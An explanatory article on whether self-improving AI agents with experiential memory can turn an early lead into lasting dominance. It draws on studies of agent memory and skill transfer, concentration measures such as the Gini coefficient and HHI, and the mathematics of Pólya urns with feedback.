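# Compounding Advantage and Early Lock-In Among Self-Improving AI Agents

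## What compounding advantage and lock-in mean for AI agents

Compounding advantage is a lead that helps produce a larger lead. Lock-in is a state that persists after its original cause has gone, and that would take more money or effort to reverse than anyone able to do so will spend. Sociologists and economists have long used these ideas to explain how one scientist, firm or technology pulls far ahead of others that were about as good at the start. The same problem now arises for AI agents, software systems that pursue goals with some autonomy, because many of them store and reuse records of their past work. An agent that has done more jobs may do the next one better, and therefore get more jobs. It is an open question whether this loop lets an early leader take over a setting it shares with other agents, how fast, and when it becomes too late to undo the result.

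### Two agents on a job platform

Suppose two agents, A and B, run on the same model and are equally good at cleaning up spreadsheets. Both look for work on a platform where clients post jobs and agents bid for them. A joins in March and B in April. After each job, A writes down which file formats broke its script, how long the work took and what the client complained about. When B joins, A already has these notes and a public rating, and B has neither. Platforms roughly like this exist. In *Crypto Exchange unveils marketplace where AI agents can hire each other*, Ramesh (2026) reported the June launch of one where agents pay each other automatically and build lasting reputations.

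An agent that completes a job learns from it and does better work, which earns it a higher rating or lets it bid lower, and this helps it win the next job. *When AI Agents Compete for Jobs* (Chiu, Zhang and van der Schaar, 2025) simulates a platform where this happens, and its formulas give a rough idea of what a month's head start is worth. The platform scores each bid as q^0.6 / x^0.4, where q is the agent's rating between 0 and 1 and x is its price as a fraction of the client's budget. The rating is a running average of past performance that favours recent jobs, blended with a default value for newcomers.

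If the default rating is 0.5 and both agents deliver work worth 0.9, A's rating levels off near 0.85 under the simulation's standard settings. To match A's score when competing for its first job, B has to bid about 45 percent of A's price. After one completed job it can bid 75 percent, and after five jobs 94 percent, so B's rating handicap is large at first but mostly gone after five jobs. But if A's notes raise the quality of its work from 0.90 to 0.95, B must bid about 7 percent less than A for as long as that quality gap lasts.

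The self-improvement loop can break at several points, the first being when an agent tries to learn from experience. *Agent Plasticity* (Singh, Bakhtin and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on chess over 20 rounds of revision. Their weights stayed frozen, but each model could rewrite its own saved tools and notes between rounds. In the harder setting, the score of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on games it had not learned from rose from 37.5 percent to an average of 73.3 percent over the last five checkpoints. Given the same number of chances to learn, several other models stayed near their starting level and a few got worse. For each mistake, the researchers checked whether a relevant note was missing, present but unused, or used without preventing the error. Agents that learned little often left relevant notes unused, while agents that learned a lot used their notes but sometimes still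 made mistakes.

A note can also do harm. Du (2026), in *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents*, warns that one bad entry can spoil decisions for many steps. The value of additional notes may also diminish early. In tests of a self-improving agent, *Mem²Evolve* (2026) reports that a fairly small initial memory brought most of the gain and that enlarging it added less and less. If that holds on the job platform, B needs only a few weeks of work to learn most of what A knows. But in *Hyperagents* (2026), agents that began with self-improvements learned in earlier runs progressed faster and finished higher in a new domain than agents that began without them.

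For the loop to continue, better work also has to bring in the next job. It won't if clients choose on price alone or if A is already at capacity. Rivals may improve as well. *RLRF* (2025) describes contests in which agents rewrite documents to rank higher in search results. An agent trained on the ranking system's feedback had a clear advantage in round 1, but that advantage had shrunk by round 30 because its rivals had learned from the competition.

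### The terms

The OECD describes AI agents as systems that perceive and act on their environment with a degree of autonomy, use tools where needed, and adapt to changing inputs. Many agents fit that description but never improve. *A Survey of Self-Evolving Agents* (Gao, Geng and colleagues, 2025) reserves the term "self-evolving" for an agent that changes its parameters, context, tools or structure in response to its own experience, to perform better later. The change has to last, so an agent that accepts a correction in one conversation but loses it by the next does not qualify.

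Experiential memory means the records or lessons an agent stores from its own past attempts and uses in later ones. *Memory in the Age of AI Agents* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes it from factual memory, which holds knowledge about users and surroundings, and working memory, which holds the material of the current task. A's note that a certain client writes dates with the day before the month is factual. Its note that it can prevent crashes by splitting large files first is experiential and helps with every client.

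A shared environment is one where several agents compete for, or affect, the same tasks, customers, money or attention. When agent A wins a job there, agent B loses both the fee and what it would have learned from the job, so learning and competition should be analyzed together.

Dominance means that one agent or a few hold most of the resource that all the agents compete for. An outcome shows path dependence when the order of early events affects it, and not only the quality of the competitors. One could check for this on the platform by swapping the arrival dates. If B then ends up ahead, the order of arrival decided the outcome. Lock-in is a stricter condition. To check for it, one would remove the original cause, for instance by giving B a copy of A's notes, then see whether A keeps its position and measure the reversal cost, which is the money, tasks or time needed to take that position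 away.

### Three separate claims

An agent's lead can grow without ending in dominance, and an agent can be dominant without its dominance being hard to reverse.

A limit on capacity can stop a growing lead well short of dominance. In one experiment by Chiu and colleagues, eight language models and two fixed strategies competed for sixteen jobs per round, with at most three for any one agent. No agent could take more than 19 percent of the jobs, however high its rating. The most successful model ended with a market share of 15 percent.

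Specialisation can also keep any one agent from leading everywhere. *Emergent Specialization in Learner Populations* (2026) describes an algorithm in which agents spread out into different niches, even though only the winner of each round learns. They spread out because an agent that keeps losing to a near-copy of itself does better elsewhere. Each agent's lead then grows within its own niche.

Dominance can be cheap to reverse. Suppose there is no capacity limit and A holds 80 percent of all spreadsheet jobs purely because of its rating. By the scoring formula above, if A keeps bidding 100, an equally good newcomer can match it by bidding 45, 75, 85, 90 and 92 on its first five jobs. The newcomer gives up 113 in total, a little more than the fee for one job. Anyone with modest savings would pay that, so A is dominant but not locked in. This is a rough estimate, because A might cut its own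 price and the simulation adds random noise to the scores. But suppose every client has spent weeks connecting A to its accounting system. A challenger would then have to cover the expense of redoing that work for each client, and quite possibly none would.

Lock-in can occur without a dominant agent. If five agents each held a fifth of the clients, and the same kind of connection tied all those clients to their agents, market shares would stay fixed even though no agent led.

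### Measuring concentration and movement

The Gini coefficient measures inequality from 0, when all have the same share, to nearly 1, when one of many holds everything. For a market, it is the average absolute difference in share across all ordered pairs of agents, including each agent paired with itself, divided by twice the average share. With n agents, the maximum is (n − 1)/n, which is 0.8 for five agents.

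The Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI) is the sum of the squared market shares of all firms in a market. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Herfindahl-Hirschman Index* page gives the example of four firms with shares of 30, 30, 20 and 20 percent, which have an HHI of 900 + 900 + 400 + 400 = 2,600. A monopoly has an HHI of 10,000. US agencies consider a market highly concentrated if its HHI is above 1,800 and moderately concentrated if it is between 1,000 and 1,800. Shares can also be written as fractions of 1, though official documents do this less often (ProMarket, 2024). The same four firms then have an HHI of 0.26, and a monopoly has an HHI of 1.

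The Gini coefficient and the HHI can give conflicting results. Five equal agents have a Gini coefficient of 0, which means perfect equality, but an HHI of 2,000, which counts as "highly concentrated", because the HHI also depends on the number of competitors.

Neither measure shows which agent holds which share. Tracking that requires a measure of rank mobility, the extent to which competitors change places over time. A simple version counts how many pairs of agents have reversed their order since the month before. Five agents form ten pairs. Here is an invented market over four months, with shares in percent.

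| | Month 1 | Month 2 | Month 3 | Month 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 24 | 25 | 5 | 25 |
| Agent B | 22 | 15 | 25 | 7 |
| Agent C | 20 | 30 | 12 | 3 |
| Agent D | 18 | 10 | 18 | 50 |
| Agent E | 16 | 20 | 40 | 15 |
| Gini coefficient | 0.08 | 0.20 | 0.33 | 0.45 |
| HHI (to 10,000) | 2,040 | 2,250 | 2,718 | 3,408 |
| HHI (to 1) | 0.204 | 0.225 | 0.272 | 0.341 |
| Pairs reversed, of 10 | – | 4 | 6 | 5 |

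Inequality rises every month on both measures, but each month has a different leader. About half of the pairs of agents swap order from one month to the next, as they would if the ranking were shuffled at random. Averaged over the four months, the agents' shares lie between 16 and 24 percent, with a Gini coefficient of 0.08, no higher than in the first month. If A had held the top share every month, B the second, and so on, the monthly Gini and HHI figures would be the same, but the four-month Gini coefficient would be 0.27. A rising Gini coefficient alone therefore can't show that an early leader is pulling away, because the top shares may be growing while going to different agents each month.

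The same caution applies to simulations. In markets of 100 agents that acted at random, Chiu and colleagues found that the Gini coefficient fell from 0.70 with a single type of job to 0.24 with 64 types, each with its own rating. This is good evidence that having more types of job spreads the work more evenly, but it doesn't show whether the same agents stayed on top.

### Where the ideas come from

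The sociologist Robert K. Merton gave the pattern its best-known name in *The Matthew Effect in Science* (1968), after the verse in the Gospel of Matthew in which those who have receive more. The paper described how famous scientists got more credit than unknown ones for comparable work. Twenty years later, *The Matthew Effect in Science, II* cited two papers that the biologists Richard Lewontin and John Hubby had co-written and published back to back. The one with the better-known Lewontin as senior author had about 525 citations, and the other had 310, though the match is imperfect because one paper described a method and the other its results. Merton defined cumulative advantage as a process in which early advantages bring further ones, so that gaps widen "until dampened by countervailing processes". His examples of countervailing processes included gifted juniors who leave to avoid being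 overshadowed by their mentors, and poorer universities that put all their money into a few departments. He called this speculation, but he expected leading departments to decline and others to rise.

In the 1980s the economist W. Brian Arthur applied related reasoning to competing technologies, where each adoption can make a technology more attractive to the next adopter and small early accidents can settle which one wins. Merton described equally good work receiving unequal recognition, whereas in Arthur's account the leading product can itself become more valuable with use. Agent A has both advantages, because its rating brings it recognition and its notes can make it more valuable with use.

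### Agentic inequality

*Agentic Inequality* (Sharp, Bilgin and colleagues, 2025) focuses on the people and organisations behind AI agents. It defines agentic inequality as the gaps in power and results that can open up when some people have agents and others do not, or when some have better agents or more of them. The paper describes three dimensions of this inequality. Availability is whether someone can get and use an agent at all, which depends on price, infrastructure, language and skill. Quality covers reasoning, speed, reliability, access to tools and disposition, which matters because an aggressive agent may do well in a negotiation and badly in customer service. Quantity is the number of agents one user can run.

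The example changes most when one owner can run many agents. A limit of three jobs per agent restrains A, but not an owner who runs twenty copies of A that all read and write the same notes. Sharp and colleagues add that returns may fall steeply when the agents are very alike, so twenty copies need not be worth twenty times as much as one. They also describe a loop in which a dominant firm uses its private data to build better agents, which attract more users, who generate more data. They give equal attention to the opposite possibility, that capable agents become cheap and widely available, so a start-up could run operations that once needed a large staff.

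How much the advantage of stronger agents adds to older forms of inequality is disputed. *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (2026) cites early evidence that weaker agents predictably lose when they negotiate with stronger ones, but leaves open whether this is more troubling than existing inequality. It also predicts that agents will reduce online platforms' power over their users.

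Sharp and colleagues warn that once patterns of use are entrenched, they are far harder to reshape. This warning rests on argument rather than measurement, and they describe many of the technologies involved as largely unmeasured. The indicators they propose include rates of agent use by income group and the performance gap between free and premium agents. Tracking these figures each year would show whether the gaps were growing, but researchers would have to follow individual users over time to find out whether the same people stayed ahead.

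## How an agent turns experience into skill

Agent A's extra month on the job platform helps it only if the work makes it better at later jobs. Most agents that learn from experience do so by writing and rereading notes, while the underlying model stays the same. This often raises success rates by several percentage points, but it is less clear how much of the gain remains on new tasks, or after the agent has written many more notes.

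### The memory loop

The agent attempts a task, judges whether it succeeded, draws a lesson, stores it, and retrieves and applies it when a similar task arrives. *Agent Workflow Memory* (Wang, Mao and colleagues, 2024) describes an early version of this process for agents that operate websites. After each task, a language model judges whether the attempt succeeded. If it did, the model extracts routines that might be useful again and removes details specific to the case, so a purchase of dry cat food becomes a routine for finding any product by name. Each stored routine, or workflow, has a short description of its goal and a list of steps, and each step records the state of the page, the agent's reasoning and its action. The agent's instructions include these workflows the next time it works on that website.

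Later workflows can build on earlier ones. Once the agent had a workflow for finding a place on a map by name, it reused those steps in a longer workflow for finding the place's zip code. Wang and colleagues call this a snowball effect, and it could turn a small lead into a large one.

In *ReasoningBank*, Ouyang, Yan and colleagues (2025) built an agent that also learns from its failures and stores general advice instead of sequences of steps. Each item in its memory has a title, a one-sentence description and the advice itself. When a new task arrives, the system converts the request into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, finds the past tasks with the most similar numbers, and adds their lessons to the agent's instructions. After the attempt, a language model labels it a success or a failure and writes new items, which the system simply adds to the memory.

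Nobody tells this agent whether it succeeded, so it relies on the model's verdicts, which were right 72.7 percent of the time on a set of online shopping tasks. That was good enough, since success rates hardly differed when the researchers simulated judges with 70 to 90 percent accuracy, although a perfect judge gave the best result. Agent A may find it easier to judge its work, because its clients tell it when a spreadsheet is wrong.

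### Training the model instead

A developer can also train the model itself on records of its use. *A Survey of Agent Memory in the Second Half* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes memory inside the model, including its weights (the numbers that training adjusts), from external stores such as text records and databases. Knowledge in the weights takes up no room in the agent's instructions, and the agent doesn't have to look it up. But updating a large model is expensive and can cause catastrophic forgetting, where training on new material damages older abilities. *PATH-Bench* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives these as the reasons many agents keep the model fixed and store their experience outside it.

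Notes are also easier to inspect, correct and delete, and they can be nearly as effective as training. Lin, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Endpoint Performance*, tested agents on simulated trading and found that written skills, which the agents revised after practice, improved performance about as much as training a model on examples. The two methods differ more in who can pool the experience. An agent's notes normally cover only its own jobs, whereas a developer with access to all its customers' records could train one model on them.

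### How much agents gain

WebArena is a benchmark of 812 tasks on working websites, including a shop, a discussion forum and a site for software projects. Wang and colleagues reported that an agent with workflow memory completed 35.5 percent of them, compared with 23.5 percent for the best earlier agent that used no human-written workflows. On the map tasks, the agent's success rate rose quickly over roughly the first 40 tasks and then levelled off.

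Ouyang and colleagues later compared both kinds of memory on most of WebArena. They also tested their own kind on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs. The table gives the percentage of tasks completed.

| Model and benchmark | No memory | Workflow memory | ReasoningBank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, WebArena | 40.5 | 44.1 | 48.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, WebArena | 46.7 | 47.6 | 53.9 |
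| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, WebArena | 41.7 | 40.8 | 46.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, SWE-bench Verified | 34.2 | – | 38.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, SWE-bench Verified | 54.0 | – | 57.4 |

ReasoningBank raised scores by 3.4 to 8.3 points. Workflow memory helped much less in this test than in its original one, and one model did slightly worse with it than with no memory.

When the agent made five attempts at each WebArena task and compared them before writing its notes, its success rate rose by a further 2.4 to 3.0 points, depending on the model. Extra attempts cost money, so an agent that earns more can learn more from the same jobs if its owner spends the earnings on them.

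An agent's score can rise even if it isn't learning, because an agent that keeps trying will sometimes get lucky. *EdgeBench* (Zhu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) separated learning from luck on 17 long tasks. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 either worked continuously for twelve hours, keeping its files and feedback, or made six fresh attempts of two hours each, with only the best counted. The continuous runs scored 43.0 out of 100 and the fresh attempts 36.1. The 6.9-point difference is a fairly clean measure of how much experience helped on those tasks.

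### Do agents use their lessons?

An agent with notes may do better for reasons that have little to do with what the notes contain. *Large Language Model Agents Are Not Always Faithful Self-Evolvers* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested this in four kinds of agent by emptying their memories, scrambling them, or swapping them for unrelated material, and checking whether performance changed. The memories included both raw records of past attempts and condensed lessons.

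Agents depended heavily on the raw records. Removing them or replacing them with records of unrelated tasks sharply reduced success on most tasks. The content of condensed lessons seemed to matter less. ReasoningBank stores only condensed lessons, and deleting them lowered success on WebArena, but replacing them with corrupted advice, irrelevant advice or strings of meaningless symbols made little difference. If that is right, much of the benefit comes from having some text in that place, and agent B could have the same benefit on its first day without learning anything.

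This seems to conflict with a test by Ouyang and colleagues, in which adding lessons from failures raised success on shopping tasks from 46.5 to 49.7 percent. But the difference is only about six tasks, so it is weak evidence that the content mattered. Zhao and colleagues give three reasons why agents ignore condensed lessons: many lessons are too vague to act on, models give more weight to their immediate context than to retrieved text, and on some tasks the model's existing knowledge is enough. Larger models performed better but relied on the lessons no more than smaller ones did. The weak learners in *Agent Plasticity* also often ignored their chess notes.

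Agents seem to perform better when they choose when to consult past experience. In *Rethinking Experience Utilization in Self-Evolving Language Model Agents* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026), the same research group let each agent retrieve experience only when the agent judged that it needed to. Across seven models, this nearly always worked better than loading the experience once at the start or at every step. Two agents with identical notes can therefore differ in skill if one consults them at better moments.

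### Do skills carry over to new tasks?

A lesson from one client's spreadsheet is most useful to agent A if it also helps with the next client's. Piao, Wang and Chen (2026), in *Do Self-Evolving Skills Generalize to Held-Out Tasks?*, tested six methods of writing a skill, which is a reusable set of instructions or code. Five methods repeatedly rewrite the skill after practice, and in the sixth the model writes it once without revising it. The researchers ran each method on six benchmarks, froze the 36 resulting skills and tested them on new tasks of the same kind.

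Of these 36 skills, 21 had improved performance on the practice tasks. Five of the 21 kept the whole improvement on new tasks, thirteen kept part of it and three kept none. With ten of the 36, agents did worse than with no skill.

The failures often came from turning a fix for one task into a rule for every task. One skill had the agent create a summary file when the task required one. A later edit made the file compulsory, which raised the practice score by 5 points and lowered the score on new tasks by 5. The exact counts could easily change in a larger study, since the test sets had only 17 to 40 tasks each and every method used the same model, but ten skills performing worse than no skill is still a lot.

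Piao and colleagues also tested a method in which the agent keeps only a general guide to writing skills. The agent uses the guide to write a new skill for each task, then discards the skill. This method beat the best of the others on all six benchmarks, by 4.3 to 22.5 points. The comparison is a little unfair, because the agent could retry a task once with this method but not with the others. Still, the result suggests that A would gain more from learning how to inspect an unfamiliar spreadsheet than from memorising the column names in old ones.

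Skills transfer less well when conditions change. In the trading tests by Lin and colleagues, all five skill-writing methods beat a non-learning agent on new episodes that resembled the practice ones. When the researchers changed how market information was presented or who the opponents were, only two of the five still did. In other tests, agents learned a market pattern over three episodes before the researchers changed it. No method reliably replaced the outdated rule after two episodes of new evidence. An early leader could therefore have outdated rules to unlearn that a newcomer would not.

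### How skills erode

An agent can also lose a skill by learning other things. Yang and colleagues studied this in eight agents with different kinds of memory, on programming tasks and tasks that require software tools. They first estimated which tasks help with which others by showing three models a solved example of one task and measuring whether their scores on another rose or fell. Each agent then worked through five helpful tasks and a mixed queue of 100, and the researchers retested it on one fixed task at intervals. The agents could not store anything from the retests, so any lasting change had to come from the other tasks.

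On the programming tasks, five of the eight agents fell below the level they had reached after the first five tasks, even when 70 percent of the tasks in the queue were helpful. When 70 percent were harmful, all eight ended below that level, by 0.8 to 14.3 points.

In a shorter experiment, five helpful tasks in a row improved all eight agents. When five harmful tasks came first and five helpful ones followed, seven agents recovered. When the helpful tasks came first, five agents lost part of their gains. Yang and colleagues conclude that an agent's performance reflects its recent history more than its whole history. Task order can also change how agents rank. In a small preliminary test, four agents did the same 50 tasks in two different orders, and one fell from first place in average performance to last.

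This erosion limits the value of a head start. Suppose for simplicity that an agent does n jobs a week and its stored experience loses a fraction d of its value each week. Its useful experience then levels off at n/d. With 20 jobs a week and a 10 percent weekly loss, that is 200 jobs' worth, whether the agent has been working for one year or five. If A and B do equal amounts of work, A loses half of its original lead in experience in about seven weeks. But if A keeps winning twice as many jobs as B, it ends up with twice as much useful experience. In this model, A's lead depends on how much work it is winning now, and its early start matters only if it still affects who gets hired.

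Yang and colleagues added a filter that checks each stored item against the current task before the agent sees it. In three agents, the filter reduced forgetting in every condition they tried, by as much as 16.8 points, but it also lowered one agent's average performance on programming tasks by 2 to 3 points.

### Single agents and teams

An owner with many agents may not benefit from having them all learn from a common memory. *EvoHarnessBench* (Ke, Patil and colleagues, 2026) tested memory in single agents and in teams while the set of available tools kept growing, as often happens in commercial systems. On 454 office tasks, a single agent completed 30.2 percent without memory, 33.0 percent with unedited records of past attempts, 36.9 percent with ReasoningBank and 38.6 percent with a memory designed for tool use. A team without memory completed 30.8 percent. Of three team systems with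 memory, one did slightly better, at 32.2 percent, and the other two did worse, at 22.2 and 20.3 percent.

The single agents' gains did not extend to a second set of 63 tasks, where the agent completed 12.2 percent without memory and between 7.9 and 11.1 percent with it. Reading memory also costs money. On the office tasks, ReasoningBank roughly doubled the text the model processed, although the agent finished sooner.

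Teams did benefit when the researchers kept adding specialist agents instead of tools. Three memory systems built for teams raised the completion rate on office tasks from 8.8 percent to between 13.3 and 18.2 percent, probably because past experience helps a lead agent choose which agent to ask. In other tests, Ke and colleagues found that abstract or widely shared memories could make teams explore more and repeat work. These teams cooperate on a single task, so the results apply only loosely to twenty copies of agent A that work on separate jobs and share their notes. But they suggest that sharing notes will not automatically multiply what each copy learns.

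### When a lead in skill grows

Suppose that learning does work. Whether a lead then grows depends on how much existing skill helps an agent acquire more. Let x be an agent's skill, and let it grow at the rate

dx/dt = a·x^p

where a is the speed of learning and p measures how strongly present skill affects further learning. Dividing by x gives the percentage growth rate, a·x^(p−1). If p is below 1, this rate falls as skill rises, so the leader grows more slowly in percentage terms and the ratio of the two agents' skills shrinks towards 1. If p equals 1, both grow at the same percentage rate and the ratio stays constant. If p is above 1, the leader grows faster and the ratio diverges.

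For any p other than 1, an agent that starts with skill x₀ satisfies

x^(1−p) = x₀^(1−p) + (1−p)·a·t

and for p = 1 its skill is x₀·e^(at). Let A start at 1.1 and B at 1.0, with a = 1 for both. At time 0.9 they stand as follows.

| p | A's skill | B's skill | Ratio | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.25 | 2.10 | 1.07 | 0.14 |
| 1 | 2.71 | 2.46 | 1.10 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 110 | 10 | 11 | 100 |

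With p = 2, a 10 percent lead has grown to elevenfold. A's skill would become infinite shortly afterwards, at time 0.91, so no real agent could follow this equation for long. With p = 0.5, the ratio keeps falling and is about 1.02 at time 10.

The difference between the two agents grows in all three rows, even where the ratio shrinks. In the p = 0.5 case, the difference reaches 0.59 by time 10, nearly six times what it was at the start. Whether A's lead is growing can therefore depend on the measure. On the job platform simulated by Chiu and colleagues, scores depend on the ratio of the agents' ratings. If ratings were proportional to skill, B would have to bid 13 percent less than A at the start but only about 2 percent less at time 10.

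The example assumes that both agents learn equally fast. If they don't, a gap can last even when p is below 1, because the ratio then settles at (a_A/a_B)^(1/(1−p)), where a_A and a_B are the agents' learning speeds. With p = 0.5, an agent that learns 10 percent faster ends up 21 percent more skilled, regardless of where the two started. A permanent lead of this kind comes from learning faster, so a slower learner could not gain one by starting first.

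### What the learning curves suggest

*EdgeBench* has the most detailed measurements so far. Five models worked for twelve hours on each of 134 tasks, and their average best score so far closely followed the curve

S(t) = S_max / (1 + (t_mid/t)^β)

where S_max is the highest attainable score, t_mid is the time needed to reach half of it, and β sets how steep the rise is. Early on, this is close to a constant times t^β. Skill that grows as t^β satisfies the growth equation with p = 1 − 1/β, which is below 1 for every positive β. Later the curve flattens and growth slows further.

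The scores give a rough value for p. Claude Opus 4.8 rose from 39.0 to 45.7 between hours 2 and 4, so doubling the time raised the score by 17 percent. This means the score grew in proportion to t^0.23, which implies a p of about −3.4. A negative p means an agent improves more slowly as its score rises.

If one copy of Opus 4.8 started two hours before another, its lead would nearly disappear by the twelfth hour. Based on average scores, it would lead by 6.7 points after four hours, 2.4 after six, 1.7 after eight, 1.1 after ten and 0.4 after twelve.

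Gaps between different models lasted longer. The ratio of Opus 4.8's score to GPT-5.5's was 1.06 at hour 2, rose to 1.09 at hour 4 and was back at 1.06 by hour 12. Its ratio to GLM-5.1's score fell from 1.50 to 1.37 over the same ten hours. In points, Opus 4.8's lead over each of the other four models widened slightly. This looks like the case of unequal learners with p below 1. *EdgeBench* also found that learning speed has doubled about every three months across successive model releases. A latecomer on a newer model may therefore learn several times as fast as an older leader, unless the leader upgrades too.

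There is some compounding in these results. To explain the curve, the researchers propose that each solved part of a problem helps the agent solve others, much like the snowball effect in workflow memory. But the amount left to search grows faster than the agent's skill, so each further step takes a multiple of the time the last one took.

The curves can't show what happens over months of paid work. Scores stop at 100, so no ratio of scores could diverge for long even if the underlying skill did. Best-so-far scores never fall, which hides forgetting. Each run covers one task, whereas agent A moves between clients. p could still exceed 1 where agents improve their own methods of learning. *Hyperagents* attempted such improvement on a small scale, and it is the main worry about AI that automates AI research.

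The biggest gap in this evidence is that every model in the test got the same number of hours. On the job platform, a better agent gets more work, which could make up for slower learning. If score grows as t^0.23, an agent needs about 1.5 times as much experience as its rival to stay 10 percent ahead. Between hours 6 and 12, the curve is flatter and the agent needs about 2.8 times as much. A slightly better agent could easily get that much extra work if most clients pick the highest-rated agent, but it never will if they choose at random.

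## The mathematics of cumulative advantage

Agent A's lead lasts only if past jobs keep bringing it new ones. Mathematicians have studied this kind of process since the 1920s, using models in which coloured balls are drawn from an urn. In these models, if an agent's chance of winning rises less than in proportion to its past wins, equally good agents end up with equal shares. If it rises more than in proportion, one agent eventually wins every new job, though this can take trillions of jobs.

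### The Pólya urn

An urn holds one red ball and one black ball. Someone draws a ball at random, returns it with another of the same colour, and repeats. Each red ball stands for a job that agent A has won and each black ball for a job that agent B has won, except for the one free ball each agent starts with. An agent's chance of getting the next job equals its share of the balls. The agents are equally good, and neither learns anything.

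The chance of drawing red, red, black is 1/2 × 2/3 × 1/4, or 1/12. The chance of red, black, red is 1/2 × 1/3 × 2/4, also 1/12, as is the chance of black, red, red. The probability of a sequence depends only on how many balls of each colour it contains. After n draws, every number of red draws from 0 to n is equally likely. After 99 draws, A is as likely to have won 5 jobs as 50 or 95.

If the drawing goes on forever, the red share settles at a fixed value that is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1. A second run of the same urn would settle at a different value. *A survey of random processes with reinforcement* (Pemantle, 2007) remarks that people outside probability theory often need a long explanation to understand a random limit. The final split depends on who happens to win the early draws, not on anything about the agents themselves.

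In this urn, A's lead in jobs tends to grow, but its share doesn't. If A has 6 of 10 balls, its expected share stays at 60 percent, so its expected lead is 20 balls when the urn holds 100 and 200 when it holds 1,000. The Pólya urn can therefore produce a large and lasting lead, but it doesn't tend towards monopoly.

### How soon the share settles

When the urn holds n balls and the red share is x, the final share has an average of x and a standard deviation of

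√( x(1 − x) / (n + 1) )

For a red share of 60 percent, this gives the following.

| Balls in the urn | Standard deviation of the final share | Chance that red ends with more than half |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.15 | 75% |
| 100 | 0.05 | 98% |
| 1,000 | 0.015 | over 99.9% |

The share settles because each new ball is a smaller fraction of the total. Winning the first draw raises A's expected final share from 50 to 67 percent, while winning a draw when the urn holds 50 balls of each colour raises it by only half a percentage point.

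Economists have often called this settling "lock-in", as Pemantle notes. A settled share need not have a high reversal cost, however.

The random limit also disappears if each draw adds some balls of the other colour, as in a variant by Bernard Friedman. Even if a draw adds 1,000 balls of its own colour and only one of the other, the shares approach equality, but so slowly that the total would have to grow about 10¹⁵⁰-fold to halve A's lead. If each draw adds nine balls of its own colour and one of the other, the lead halves every time the total grows 32-fold. For the agents, adding balls of the other colour could mean that B picks up a little of what A learns on each job.

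### Stronger and weaker feedback

In a more general urn, the chance that the next ball is red can be any function of the current red share. *Limit Theorems for Proportions of Balls in a Generalized Urn Scheme* (Arthur, Ermoliev and Kaniovski, 1987) studied where the shares settle in such urns, using them as models of increasing returns. If 60 percent of the balls are red, the red share tends to rise when the chance that the next ball is red is above 60 percent, and to fall when it is below. The share can settle only where it equals that chance. *Nonlinear Adaptive Processes of Growth with General Increments* (Arthur, Ermoliev and Kaniovski) distinguished the resting points that such a process can reach from those it can't.

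The most useful special case makes an agent's chance of winning proportional to its past wins raised to a power g. Suppose there are two agents and A has 60 percent of the wins so far. A's chance of winning the next job is 55 percent if g = 0.5, which pulls its share back towards half; 60 percent if g = 1, which leaves its share where it is; and 69 percent if g = 2, which pushes its share higher.

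*Asymptotics of generalized Pólya urns with non-linear feedback* (Gottfried and Grosskinsky, 2023) derives the long-run outcomes, including for agents of unequal quality. In the model, an agent with k wins has weight a·k^g, where a is its quality, and its chance of getting the next job is its weight divided by the sum of all weights. The table applies the paper's results to two agents.

| g | Equal quality | A's quality is 10 percent higher |
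|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Equal shares | A settles at 55 percent |
| 0.9 | Equal shares | A settles at 72 percent |
| 1 | Any split can result | A's share approaches 100 percent |
| 1.5 | One agent wins every job after some point | A probably wins, unless B already has more than 55 percent |
| 2 | One agent wins every job after some point | A probably wins, unless B already has more than 52 percent |

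When g is below 1, quality affects the long-run outcome but the starting position does not, and the effect of quality grows as g approaches 1. When g is above 1, an early lead can beat higher quality, and a smaller lead is enough as g rises. The predictions in the last two rows are reliable only once the agents have done many jobs, because luck can still overturn a lead when they have done few.

At exactly g = 1, the better agent eventually takes over however far behind it starts, but very slowly. If both start with one job and we ignore luck, A has about 2,000 jobs when B has 1,000, and about 4 million when B has 1 million. *A note on Pólya urns* (2025) treats a similar case, in which one colour gains more balls per draw than the other, and points out that the colour that eventually loses can lead early on.

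*The Onset of Dominance in Balls-in-Bins Processes with Feedback* (Oliveira, 2018) presents a proof that g above 1 leads to monopoly. Each agent has an imaginary clock, independent of the other's, that rings whenever the agent wins a job. After k wins, the wait for the next ring is random, with an average of 1/k^g. The order in which the two clocks ring then has the same probabilities as the draws from the urn. If g = 2, the average waits add up to 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + …, or about 1.64, so each clock rings infinitely often within a finite time. One clock reaches infinitely many rings first, when the other has rung only a finite number of times, so the other agent never wins again. If g is 1 or less, the waits add up to infinity and both agents keep winning forever.

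An agent can also stay ahead permanently without dominating. Gottfried and Grosskinsky report that for g above 0.5, the lead changes only a finite number of times. So if g is between 0.5 and 1, one of two equal agents eventually stays ahead for good, and its lead in jobs keeps growing even as both shares approach 50 percent. On the job platform, the top agent would keep its rank but earn hardly more than the second.

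The results so far assume a single market. *The phase transition for domination in two interacting urns with power reinforcement* (2026) considers two urns, each of which receives a ball in every round. Each urn chooses the colour using the combined totals with probability p, and otherwise using only its own. When g is above 1 and p is low enough, red can take one urn while black takes the other. This disproves an earlier conjecture that any link between the urns, however weak, would give one colour a monopoly in both. A and B could likewise each dominate a different platform if clients on one give little weight to records on the other.

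### How long dominance takes

In *Balls and Bins Models with Feedback*, Drinea, Frieze and Mitzenmacher calculated exact probabilities for two bins that start with one ball each. With g = 2 and 1,000 balls in total, the chance that one bin has five balls or fewer is 86 percent. With g = 1.1, the chance that neither bin has over 80 percent of the balls is still more than 20 percent after a million balls. One bin also takes longer to dominate when both start with many balls. If each starts with 1,000, the spread of results for g = 2 at a million balls looks more like the one for g = 1.1.

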